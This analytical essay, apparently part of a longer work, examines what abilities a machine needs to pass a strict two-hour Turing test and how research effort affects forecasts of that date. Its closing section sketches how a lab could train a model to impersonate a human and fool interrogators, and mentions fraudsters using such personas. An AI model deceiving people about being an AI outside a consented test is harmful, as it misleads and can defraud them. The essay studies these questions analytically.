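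The leftover clues can explain only a little of the success. An earlier analysis found that word statistics could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. A system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, roughly the 2018 record. But to reach 90.1%, it would have to answer at least 209 of the other 236 correctly. Leakage is harder to rule out, because the sentences had been on the web for years.

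Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow type of sentence. For the purpose of forecasting a Turing test, he was right, because RoBERTa, which scored 90.1%, fills in missing words and cannot hold a conversation. A machine must understand pronouns to pass a strict test, but it may still be years from passing once it does.

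In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues still considered common sense a major unsolved problem and pointed to the nonsense that language models often produced. That judgement is now old, and a commentary in *Nature*, as ZDNet Korea summarised it in February 2026, replies that current models can predict what happens if you drop a glass or a pillow on a tiled floor. But this question is very easy, and models have probably read many descriptions of glasses breaking. The Turing test experiments provide better evidence. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful that Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked, so lapses of common sense can't have been common or obvious in those games. Experts with two hours to ask questions might still find such lapses.

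### Rating Flugblogs

The cognitive scientist Robert French thought that a different type of question would always expose a machine. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he proposed asking about associations that people have but can't explain. For example, the interrogator asks both partners to rate, from 0 to 10, how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, and then for big air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water. Most people would presumably rate it higher for the bags. The word sounds a bit like "flab", "blob" and "ugly", which is bad for a cereal but matters less for an inflatable shoe. People aren't taught these associations at school, and in 1990 no program could look them up.

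French's interrogator prepares by putting the same questions to a sample of people. One way to use the answers is to take each partner's rating rᵢ for question i, subtract the average human rating mᵢ, and add up the squares:

D = Σ (rᵢ − mᵢ)²

People disagree, so the human foil's total won't be zero. A machine with odd associations should have a larger total, provided the interrogator asks enough questions. But a machine that always gave the average human answer would have a total near zero, which no real person would achieve, so the interrogator would have to be suspicious of very low totals too.

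French concluded that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass. He meant this as a criticism of the test, because any intelligence that had grown up differently would fail. His argument and Kapor's later argument from experience both assume that a machine can't learn from text what people learn by living. French's is better because it gives the interrogator a question whose answer probably isn't in any book.

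Even so, the answer might be spread over millions of texts. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), the computer scientist Peter Turney tried a sample of French's questions on a program that only counted how often words appeared together on some 350 million web pages. The program gave reasonable ratings. By 2012 French had softened his position. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, a short article in *Science*, he suggested that recordings of what huge numbers of people see, hear and say might let a computer answer such questions without having lived a human life.

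No one seems to have published a test of current language models on French's own rating tasks. In a related test of word associations, described in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues gave people and five language programs 1,500 prompts, each a cue word to be answered with one other word. Human judges then saw a cue and a reply and decided whether a person or a machine had answered. They labelled people's replies human 58% of the time and machines' replies human 53% of the time. GPT-3, released in 2020, did best at 59%. Asking more questions of this kind wouldn't help an ordinary interrogator against GPT-3, because its replies already seemed as human as people's.

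A simple statistical program trained on labelled examples did far better than the human judges at the same task. So machines' associations differed from people's, as French expected, but in ways that people reading single replies didn't notice. French's interrogator, who arrives with survey results, is more like the program than the judges. Whether his questions would work in a strict test therefore depends on whether the organisers let interrogators bring statistics. Turing's "average" interrogator would be unlikely to bring them, but a determined expert might.

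### From words to a body

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wanted a test that a machine couldn't pass by typing alone. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) discusses his *Total Turing Test*, in which a robot has to deal with objects and people, as well as words, in a way that nobody can tell from a human's. It must be able to recognise a cup, pick it up and talk sensibly about it, for example, but its internal workings don't have to resemble a human's.

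Harnad's argument for adding a body starts from what he called the *symbol grounding problem*. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese would look up each word and find only more words they didn't know, without ever connecting any of them to things in the world. Harnad thought that some words must therefore connect directly to the senses, and that others can build on them. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can pick out a zebra on first seeing one.

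A text-only machine might not understand its own words, however well it talks. It might also talk badly, because it lacks what a speaker gets from the senses. Harnad suspected that passing even the typed test would take many of a robot's abilities. A Turing test measures only how well a machine talks, so the date of a pass depends on whether a machine can talk well without senses, not on whether it understands what it says.

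The claim that machines need perception to pass in practice looks doubtful for short tests. Image input might have helped GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but LLaMA-3.1-405B handles only text and still won 56% of its five-minute games. People wrote its training text, and their descriptions apparently preserve much of what they saw and felt. The South China Morning Post reported related work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on whether language models develop humanlike representations of objects. Finding such representations would fit this explanation, although grouping objects as people do is much easier than answering a judge's probing questions about them.

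The *Nature* commentary dismisses the need for a body by citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated through text and synthetic speech and was no less intelligent for it. His example shows that a thinker can converse without a working body, but he had walked, eaten and handled things for years before his illness, so it doesn't show that one can learn to converse without ever having had a working body. LLaMA is a better counterexample to Harnad because it never had a body.

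### Six things to imitate

If a test allows images, the machine must see as people do. Zhang and colleagues measured this alongside language in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. Their September 2025 preprint describes 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, and 72,191 judgments of such answers. Most judgments came from 1,916 human judges, who saw one answer at a time and said whether a human or a machine had produced it.

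People and machines did three language tasks (associating words, captioning images and holding conversations) and three vision tasks (naming an image's main colour, listing three things in it and looking around it). For the last task, judges saw either a person's recorded eye movements or a program's simulated ones. Zhang and colleagues score each task by averaging the share of human answers that judges called human and the share of machine answers they called machine. A machine that imitated people perfectly would score 50%, and one that judges could always tell apart from people would score 100%.

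| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversations | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Objects seen | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% |

The machines came about as close to passing in vision as in language. Different programs did different tasks, but Zhang and colleagues also tested one general model, GPT-4o, on all six. It scored between 44% and 56% without being trained specifically for any of them.

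These are low standards for vision, however. A judge who sees only the word "blue" has little evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote it. People are also poor judges of eye movements. When Zhang and colleagues placed the same movements over different images, judges were right 50% of the time, so they don't seem to know how eyes normally move across an image. They did notice something wrong in 82% of cases when the eyes appeared to stay fixed on one random spot.

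Seeing accurately also proved to be a different skill from seeing like a person. The captioning program GIT beat BLIP on the standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP fooled more judges. If people mistake a half-hidden dog for a wolf, a program that correctly labels it a dog imitates them less well than one that makes the same mistake. A strict test with images would therefore require a machine to predict what people overlook.

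Interrogators could also ask follow-up questions about an image, which Zhang and colleagues' judges couldn't do. Machines are further behind in speech, and no comparable results exist for the Total Turing Test, in which a robot has to pass in person.

### When the judge asks the questions

In the conversation task, judges read finished transcripts of up to 24 messages instead of talking to anyone themselves. Even an old chatbot, Blenderbot, did well under these conditions. Judges took its conversations with other machines for human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two people.

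Zhang and colleagues then ran a three-party test on a phone app, in which the judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo for up to 20 exchanges. The judges were right every time. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but it had seemed nearly human in the transcripts. It was easier to detect this time because the judges could choose the subject. They asked about age and family, tried technical terms from physics and chemistry that most people wouldn't know, and sometimes asked unsafe questions, to which the model replied that it was an AI program and couldn't help.

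Some of the failures were therefore due to company policy, not a lack of ability. In a follow-up with 28 judges and 188 games, Zhang and colleagues used LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards switched off, and the judges started making mistakes. The judges did better with more exchanges, though no game had more than eight.

Two further results are relevant to choosing interrogators for a strict test. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who were better than other judges at recognising machine answers but not human ones. Telling judges after each practice trial whether they had been right brought only small improvements, none statistically significant. Practice was short, so a day of it might still help, but people evidently don't learn to spot machines quickly.

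### Two hours in character

A two-hour conversation is not long by the standards of a language model's memory. People in another recent experiment exchanged about 64 messages of seven words each in ten minutes. At that pace, two hours would produce

12 × 64 × 7 ≈ 5,400 words

which a current model can reread in full before each reply. Forgetting, a serious weakness of PC Therapist, is no longer a reason for a machine to fail.

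Using what is in memory is harder. If the machine says it has a sister in Leeds and the interrogator mentions trains an hour later, it has to recall her without being asked, as people do. Its life story also has to be consistent and detailed enough to hold up under questioning. A programmer can write a long biography in advance, or the model can make up details as it goes and keep to them. A profile can supply facts such as where the machine grew up, but not feelings about them. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a random personal profile in Zhang and colleagues' app, but still struggled to talk about feelings and values in a human way.

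Keeping up with current events is the easiest requirement to meet. A model's training stops at some date, so an interrogator could expose it by asking about this morning's news. Jones and Bergen addressed this by putting recent news into the model's instructions. A model with web access could look up the news itself, but it would have to avoid showing more knowledge of it than a person would plausibly have.

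According to Rao, the persona prompts in San Diego worked partly by getting models to make the sort of mistakes people make. Plausible ignorance is harder to sustain over two hours than in a five-minute game, where a model can simply answer a hard question with "no idea lol". In the longer test, the gaps in its knowledge have to be consistent. Someone who has never heard of entropy shouldn't later explain why heat pumps are efficient, and someone who writes well about medieval trade has probably heard of the Black Death. An expert interrogator could ask about the same subject at several levels of difficulty and look for a pattern of knowledge that no education would produce.

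Length and typing errors are simpler to imitate. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) describes a French study in which models with a detailed persona wrote answers averaging 39 words, against 38 for people. The interrogators were also language models, and they never identified a machine with this persona. However, they decided "human" in 218 of 238 tests and were slightly more suspicious of real people than of machines, so the study is better evidence that the interrogators were credulous than that the personas were convincing.

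Finally, the machine must not answer too fast or too regularly. Zhang and colleagues added delays to imitate typing, but differences in timing remained. Matching the average human delay is easy, but people reply quickly to some messages and wander off before answering others. A machine that takes as long to answer "hi" as a question about its father's funeral could give itself away to a judge who times its replies.

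### Pretending to be one particular man

Wellyanto and colleagues tackled several of these problems at once by building an impersonator of their lead author, which his friends chose over him in 7 of 20 games. They first ran the game with humans only, with one friend imitating another while a third guessed who was who. The guessers were right in 17 of 30 games (57%), which is not significantly better than chance. If friends can barely recognise each other under these rules, fooling them is a fairly easy test for a machine.

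From interviews after these games, Wellyanto and colleagues learned that people look for writing style, personality and facts about a person's life. They gave the model material on each:

- 434,085 old messages from the author's conversations, of which the program retrieved 50 relevant passages for each reply
- a description of his writing habits
- his results on a 120-question personality test
- a 2,400-word autobiography.

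The experimenters used an existing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, without further training. It waited at least ten seconds before each reply and then typed at 40 words a minute. Its replies took about 25 seconds, close to the median of 26 for people. People's times varied much more, but nobody seems to have noticed. When the experimenters asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected one, and none of them mentioned timing.

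The machine imitated the author's style well but overdid it. Friends noticed too many emojis, the same greeting three times, and a mistimed catchphrase that the author normally saves for the end of a conversation. The machine also summarised what everyone had said, gave vague answers to direct questions, and ignored an insult that the real author would have answered. Wellyanto and colleagues say their instructions may have caused some of this, since they told the machine to stay on topic. However, it repeated itself even though they had told it not to.

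The machine was weakest at using a shared past. One friend recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The machine was given the same exchange but made no use of it. It once mentioned the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, which confused a friend who didn't know whether the author had ever been to New York.

A strict Turing test doesn't require a machine to imitate a particular person. A stranger can't tell whether a catchphrase comes too early, and the machine may invent a past. But a stranger could still notice the exaggeration, repetition and failure to push back, given two hours instead of ten minutes.

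### What a strict test requires

The abilities can be sorted by the kind of test that needs them:

| Ability | Where a machine needs it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent language and everyday common sense | Any strict test | Good enough for fifteen minutes with laypeople |
| Remembering the conversation | Any strict test | Solved for two hours of text |
| Using a life story naturally | Any strict test | Unreliable |
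| Consistent, plausible ignorance | Any strict test | Works briefly with a persona prompt |
| Typical human associations | Text tests, if interrogators bring statistics | Fools people but not trained programs |
| Seeing and describing images as people do | Tests with images | Close in simple tasks without follow-up questions |
| A human-sounding voice | Tests with sound | Well short of real people |
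| Acting in the physical world | Total Turing Test | No comparable results |
| A body, a human childhood or hand-written facts about the world | Apparently no text-only test | Text-trained models pass short games without them |

The last row is provisional, since the evidence for it comes from games of fifteen minutes or less. If models keep failing two-hour tests on questions about bodily experience, Kapor and Harnad will have been right about strict tests, and wrong only about how long an interrogator needs to detect the lack of that experience. If models fail because they repeat themselves or never disagree, the cause is more likely to be their training than their lack of a body. Companies train their models to be agreeable and to summarise helpfully, but they could train one to be stubborn and forgetful.

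## How far research effort moved the date

Forecasters have disagreed about how much research effort matters almost as much as about the date itself. Turing's calculation with sixty workers implies that doubling the workforce halves the wait. Kurzweil expected an extra research programme to make little difference, and the experts at AGI-09 thought that $100 billion a year would bring the date forward by only a few years. These opinions can be compared using a simple formula, and later surveys of AI researchers provide some numbers for it.

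### A formula for the wait

Suppose that passing the test requires a fixed amount of progress, and that yearly progress is proportional to effort raised to the power b. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows that progress works this way. If the wait is T years at the present level of effort, then k times the effort shortens it to

T / k^b

At b = 1, doubling the effort halves the wait, as in Turing's calculation. At b = 0, effort makes no difference. Values in between describe diminishing returns. At b = 0.5, for example, research needs four times the effort to go twice as fast.

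The typical AGI-09 respondent expected to wait 31 years. If the field was spending $1 billion a year and got $100 billion a year instead, k would be 100. With b = 0.5, the wait would shrink to 31/10, or about 3 years. The extra money would shorten the wait by only 3 years if b were about 0.02.

Such a low value has absurd consequences. The same formula implies that dismissing 99 of every 100 researchers would lengthen the wait from 31 years to only 34, and few respondents can have believed that. More likely, they thought that money couldn't shorten most of the wait at all, because tools take time to mature and good ideas come when they come. If F is the part of the wait that money can't touch, the formula becomes

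F + (T − F) / k^b

With b = 0.5 and F = 27.7 years, a hundredfold increase in effort still saves only 3 years, but cutting effort to a hundredth nearly doubles the wait, to 61 years. This is a much more sensible opinion. The respondents could therefore have believed in ordinary returns to research and still expected the increase to save little time.

They may have been partly right because computers were too expensive in 2009, though few of them gave that reason. At the average pace Kurzweil gives, one doubling every eighteen months, a dollar bought about 1,600 times as much computation in 2025 as in 2009. A funder who spent the whole $100 billion on computers in 2009 would have got as much computation as about $60 million bought in 2025. That is probably less than companies now spend on training a single leading model. Some of the money could have gone to making better chips sooner, but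 chip factories take years to build.

### When effort is growing anyway

Both versions of the formula assume that effort would otherwise stay constant. Suppose instead that it is already growing at a continuous rate g. A k-fold increase then gives the field today what it would have had anyway after ln(k)/g years, so it can't bring the date forward by more than that. For k = 10 and g = 0.2 (about 22% a year), the limit is

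ln(10) / 0.2 ≈ 11.5 years

The limit doesn't depend on b. With b = 0.5 and an expected wait of 31 years, a tenfold increase in effort saves 10.6 years, close to the limit. If effort had otherwise stayed constant, the same increase would have saved 21 years.

This is a respectable version of Kurzweil's view that effort is part of the trend, but it can't explain the AGI-09 answers. A hundredfold increase in effort would save at most 3 years only if effort were already more than quadrupling every year, and nobody in 2009 had reason to expect that.

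How fast research effort will grow is very uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of human research effort at 4% a year, and its lowest estimate for research done by AI systems is a twelvefold increase every year over the next decade. A tenfold increase in effort could bring the date forward by up to 59 years at 4% growth, but by at most eleven months at twelvefold growth. An outside funder will therefore have little influence on the date if AI systems come to do most AI research, and more influence while people still do most of it.

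### What if there had been half as much?

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has asked AI researchers to look back over a decade they worked through and estimate how much less progress AI would have made with less of one input. For example, if there had really been 1,000 researchers, respondents should imagine 500 of the same quality. This question is more useful than the one about $100 billion because respondents can draw on experience and don't have to imagine an unprecedented sum.

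The median answers come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022):

| Input | Imagined change | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' effort | Half as much | 30% | 25% |
| Cost of computing | Fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Work on training data | Half as much | 40% | 50% |
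| Funding | Half as much | 40% | 35% |
| Progress in algorithms | Half as much | 50% | 50% |

If halving the number of researchers slows progress by 30%, half the field would have needed a little over 14 years to do what the whole field did in ten. Jones and Bergen announced in March 2025 that GPT-4.5 had passed their five-minute test. If the 30% loss applied to the decade before that, the announcement would have come in about 2029 with half the researchers.

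The answers can also be turned into values of b. If half the effort gives a fraction (1 − L) of the progress, then

b = −log₂(1 − L)

| Basis | b | A 31-year wait with 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's sixty workers | 1 | 4 months |
| Funding, 2016 survey | 0.74 | 1 year |
| Funding, 2022 survey | 0.62 | 1.8 years |
| Researchers, 2016 survey | 0.51 | 2.9 years |
| Researchers, 2022 survey | 0.42 | 4.6 years |
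| AGI-09, if the money saved 3 years | 0.02 | 28 years |

The AI Impacts respondents seem to have considered research effort far more important than the experts at AGI-09 did. But the last column is a long extrapolation from their answers. Someone who thinks that halving the field would reduce its progress by 30% may also think that a hundred times as many researchers would mostly get in each other's way. Returns to effort are probably lower for a large increase than for a cut, and if more effort can't shorten part of the wait, these figures are much too short.

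The answers also have problems. Only 59 to 71 people answered each part in 2016. In 2022 the median respondent expected halving the work on training data to reduce progress more than halving all funding, although funding pays for most of that work. Differences between respondents may explain this, because each person answered only some of the parts. The computing question is harsher than the one about researchers, because computers would have ended the decade four times as expensive. "Progress in algorithms" is hardly an input, because better algorithms are a large part of what researchers produce.

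Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put the question to a sample of the 2,778 researchers they surveyed in 2023. Cheaper computing again ranked as the most important input. Researchers' effort and progress in algorithms ranked last, although algorithms had tied for first in 2016. Grace and colleagues also noticed suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100%, which suggest that some people misunderstood the question. An answer of 100% means that AI would have made no progress in ten years with half as many researchers.

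Grace and colleagues nonetheless think the answers count against the common view that cheap computing drives nearly all progress, since respondents considered all five inputs important. *Resource Democratization*, by Musser and Dunham, surveyed more than 500 AI researchers about their own work and found more concern about shortages of talent and data than about access to computers. This doesn't contradict the other result, because cheap computing can explain most of the field's progress over a decade even if a lack of qualified applicants is holding up a particular project this year.

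These opinions are a poor substitute for measurements. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) proposed linking progress to research effort, hardware and data, but noted that fitting such models would require historical data that researchers had not yet gathered, and numbers for kinds of progress they had only described in words. The surveyors told respondents that "progress in AI capabilities" was an imprecise concept and asked for approximate answers. The surveys show at most that b is probably well above 0.02 for small changes in effort.

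### Seven times the imaginary sum

Something like the scenario in the 2009 survey has since happened. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). This is more than seven times the sum AGI-09 respondents were asked to imagine, or nearly five times after adjusting for inflation, and 725 times the sum in the misprinted questionnaires.

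The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, concludes that general-purpose AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047, after moving by only one year in the six years before 2022.

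This investment isn't a clean test of whether the AGI-09 experts were right about money, because they were asked to imagine funding for research and development. Most of the investment goes into data centres, which also run search engines, store other companies' files and serve existing models. Money spent on answering customers' questions doesn't fund research, although what those customers pay may fund some later.

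A bigger difficulty is that progress also caused spending: companies invested more because language models had started to work. The money planned for 2026 can't have helped GPT-4.5 in the games that Jones and Bergen reported in March 2025. Generative AI companies had already reportedly raised more than $56 billion in venture capital in 2024, according to TechSpot. But by then the main ideas existed and investors could see what they were buying, whereas in 2009 nobody could have shown them a system like ChatGPT.

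Early arrival also has two possible explanations. The money may have sped up progress, or the experts may have overestimated how much progress the test requires, in which case machines would have passed the test early with less money too. To tell which is right, we would have to rerun history with the same researchers and ideas but a 2009 budget.

A funder in 2009 might not have backed the right work. In a poll that Müller and Bostrom ran a few years later, experts could pick several approaches as likely to contribute most to human-level AI. According to PT-AI, the conference series whose participants made up one of the groups polled, cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%, and these three together are roughly what it takes to build a language model. A funder who had divided the money according to this poll would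 have supported all three, but also a lot of other work.

TechSpot reports that 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025 thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their answer resembles the one from 2009, even though they had seen what scaling could do. They had not yet seen the models of 2026. They were also judging a route to AGI, and a machine can come much closer to passing a Turing test without becoming as versatile as a person.

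### Alexa and Meena

Almost none of this money has gone to directed effort. Two projects aimed at conversation, from the language-model era and the years just before it, were larger than anything the Loebner Prize attracted.

In 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million competition for university teams to build programs that could chat with the public through Alexa, its voice assistant. That is many times the total of the Loebner Prize's first prizes over 29 years. The winning team would get $500,000, and its university another $1 million if the program could keep up a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. The University of Washington's Sounding Board won the first final, in 2017, with an average conversation of just over ten minutes and a rating of 3.17 out of 5.

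The teams could practise on many more people than a Loebner contestant could, because ordinary Alexa users could talk to their programs and rate them. But these users knew they were talking to a machine, so a program gained nothing by pretending to be human. Despite this much money and feedback, the first attempt did not produce 20 minutes of good conversation, even with judges who mostly wanted to be entertained.

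Google's engineers instead trained a neural network for their chatbot, Meena, which Adiwardana and colleagues (2020) describe in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. The network had 2.6 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 40 billion words, mostly from public conversations on social media. Human raters judged whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. ("That's nice" makes sense after almost anything, but isn't specific.) The average of the two percentages was 86% for people, 79% for the best version of Meena and 56% for Mitsuku, the frequent Loebner winner.

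On this measure, one team at Google had closed 23 of the 30 percentage points between Mitsuku, the Loebner champion, and people. The measure is easier for machines than a Turing test because it doesn't assess whether a sensible, specific reply is one a person would give. Still, Mitsuku, which relied on years of hand-written replies, scored far below a system whose method required hardly any.

Meena is partly evidence for directed effort, because its designers wanted a human-like chatbot and chose conversations as training data. But they also found that the raters' scores rose closely in line with how well the network predicted the next piece of text. Anyone who improves that kind of prediction for another purpose, such as translation or programming, is therefore likely to improve conversation without intending to. The later models tested in San Diego came from companies that had improved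 prediction for general purposes, and the experimenters needed only a persona prompt to make two of them pass convincingly as human.

Suppose general research takes A years to produce a capable model, and the last step, disguising it as a human, takes D years of directed work. The total wait is then A + D. If D is a few months, a hundred times as many people writing prompts could save only a few months. But if nobody does that work, a model that could have passed keeps failing, as GPT-4.5 did without its persona. A small amount of directed effort made the difference between failing and passing, and effort beyond that had very low returns.

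Better general models may eventually make even this prompting unnecessary. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona for the Finnish experiment, but only after Segersven and Henttonen asked it to.

### Why nobody is trying very hard

Companies tune their assistants to say that they are machines, which helped the judges in Zhang and colleagues' phone app. Anthropic's published guidelines don't allow a business to have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Most other training also works against imitating people. People pay for an assistant that knows a lot, answers at once and stays polite, and an interrogator can use these traits to identify it as a machine.

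So general research effort can both help and hinder a pass. It improves the models that someone could give a human persona, but the same companies also spend money making their products less like a person when no persona is used. In the San Diego games, GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA.

Some governments also require disclosure. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design conversational systems so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Neither rule seems to prohibit a Turing test, whose participants have agreed to question a hidden machine. But both shrink the legal market for a machine that can pass, which reduces the incentive to build one.

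The market for machines that can pass as human was never large. In 2010, Goertzel and colleagues saw no compelling reason to pay for a computer that hides its abilities. AI Impacts' list of milestones includes a system that handles phone banking as well as human operators do, "without annoying customers more than humans." A bank might pay a great deal for this, but it would gain little more if customers also believed the system was human. Some people might object to a machine passing the test at all. In the AGI-09 survey, four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60% if an AGI passed it, whoever had built it.

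There is still demand for machines that can imitate people. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anybody noticing, and they point to social engineering, where fraudsters trick people into revealing secrets or handing over money. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to work on personas, consistent life stories and human typing speeds. But most frauds don't require two hours with a suspicious expert, since a fraudster can drop anyone who asks awkward questions and try the next person. Fraudsters also don't publish their win rates. This directed effort could therefore improve the available methods without producing a test result that would settle any forecast.

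### A project to pass for two hours

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to call a task "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. Is a two-hour Turing test feasible in this sense?

There is a good case that, with more effort, a current model could pass a two-hour test with ordinary interrogators. The rough extrapolation from Jones and Bergen's games put GPT-5 at about 40% in such a test, around ten points short of passing. A single prompt, chosen from five, had raised GPT-4.5's score by almost 40 points. Jones and Bergen hadn't trained any model to impersonate people, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models. Wellyanto and colleagues hadn't trained their impersonator either, and the faults that friends noticed in it, such as repetition and a reluctance to push back, look like ones that training could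 reduce.

A laboratory could go about it as follows:

1. Hold a batch of two-hour games and ask the interrogators what gave the machine away.
2. Train the model on what went wrong, and to prefer the replies that worked.
3. Let a new group of interrogators read the old transcripts, and repeat.

A thousand games would take 4,000 hours of interrogators' and foils' time. At $200 an hour, that would cost $800,000, about a millionth of the four companies' planned investment. If each round took a week, a team could run about fifty a year. A team without a laboratory's permission could start from a model published for anyone to modify, such as Meta's LLaMA.

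The first objection is that each verdict, like each reward or punishment for Turing's child machine, carries at most one binary digit of information. The interrogators' explanations would help, but the Finnish games showed that people are often wrong about what they noticed. The laboratory could cheaply get millions of verdicts by replacing the interrogators with a program that detects machines, but the model might then learn to fool the program and still not fool people.

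Length is a second obstacle, because a machine that can answer forty questions about its invented life story may have no answer to the forty-first. At the pace of the fifteen-minute games, a two-hour conversation has eight times as many messages. If every message carries the same risk of a mistake that gives the machine away, it has to make such mistakes one-eighth as often to go undetected as often as it does now. Engineers often find that the last few errors are the hardest to remove, because each has a different cause.

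The strongest objection is probably that interrogators in a strict test can also increase their effort. The laboratory would learn from the games how to disguise the machine, but experts with the same week and transcripts could learn how to expose it.

Zhang and colleagues' simple statistical program was far better than human judges at recognising machines' word associations, so experts allowed to bring such tools would have an advantage that no persona has yet faced. A model trained to beat earlier interrogators may also fail against people who have since studied it.

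Within a year, a well-funded project could probably get a model to pass as human with ordinary interrogators for two hours. This doesn't seem different in kind from what a model has already done with prompting in fifteen-minute tests. With experts, the result would depend on how much they could practise against that model, which the test's organisers can decide almost as freely as a laboratory can decide its budget. The laboratory has the better chance if the experts first meet the machine on the day of the test, but the experts probably have the advantage if they can spend a week with it beforehand.
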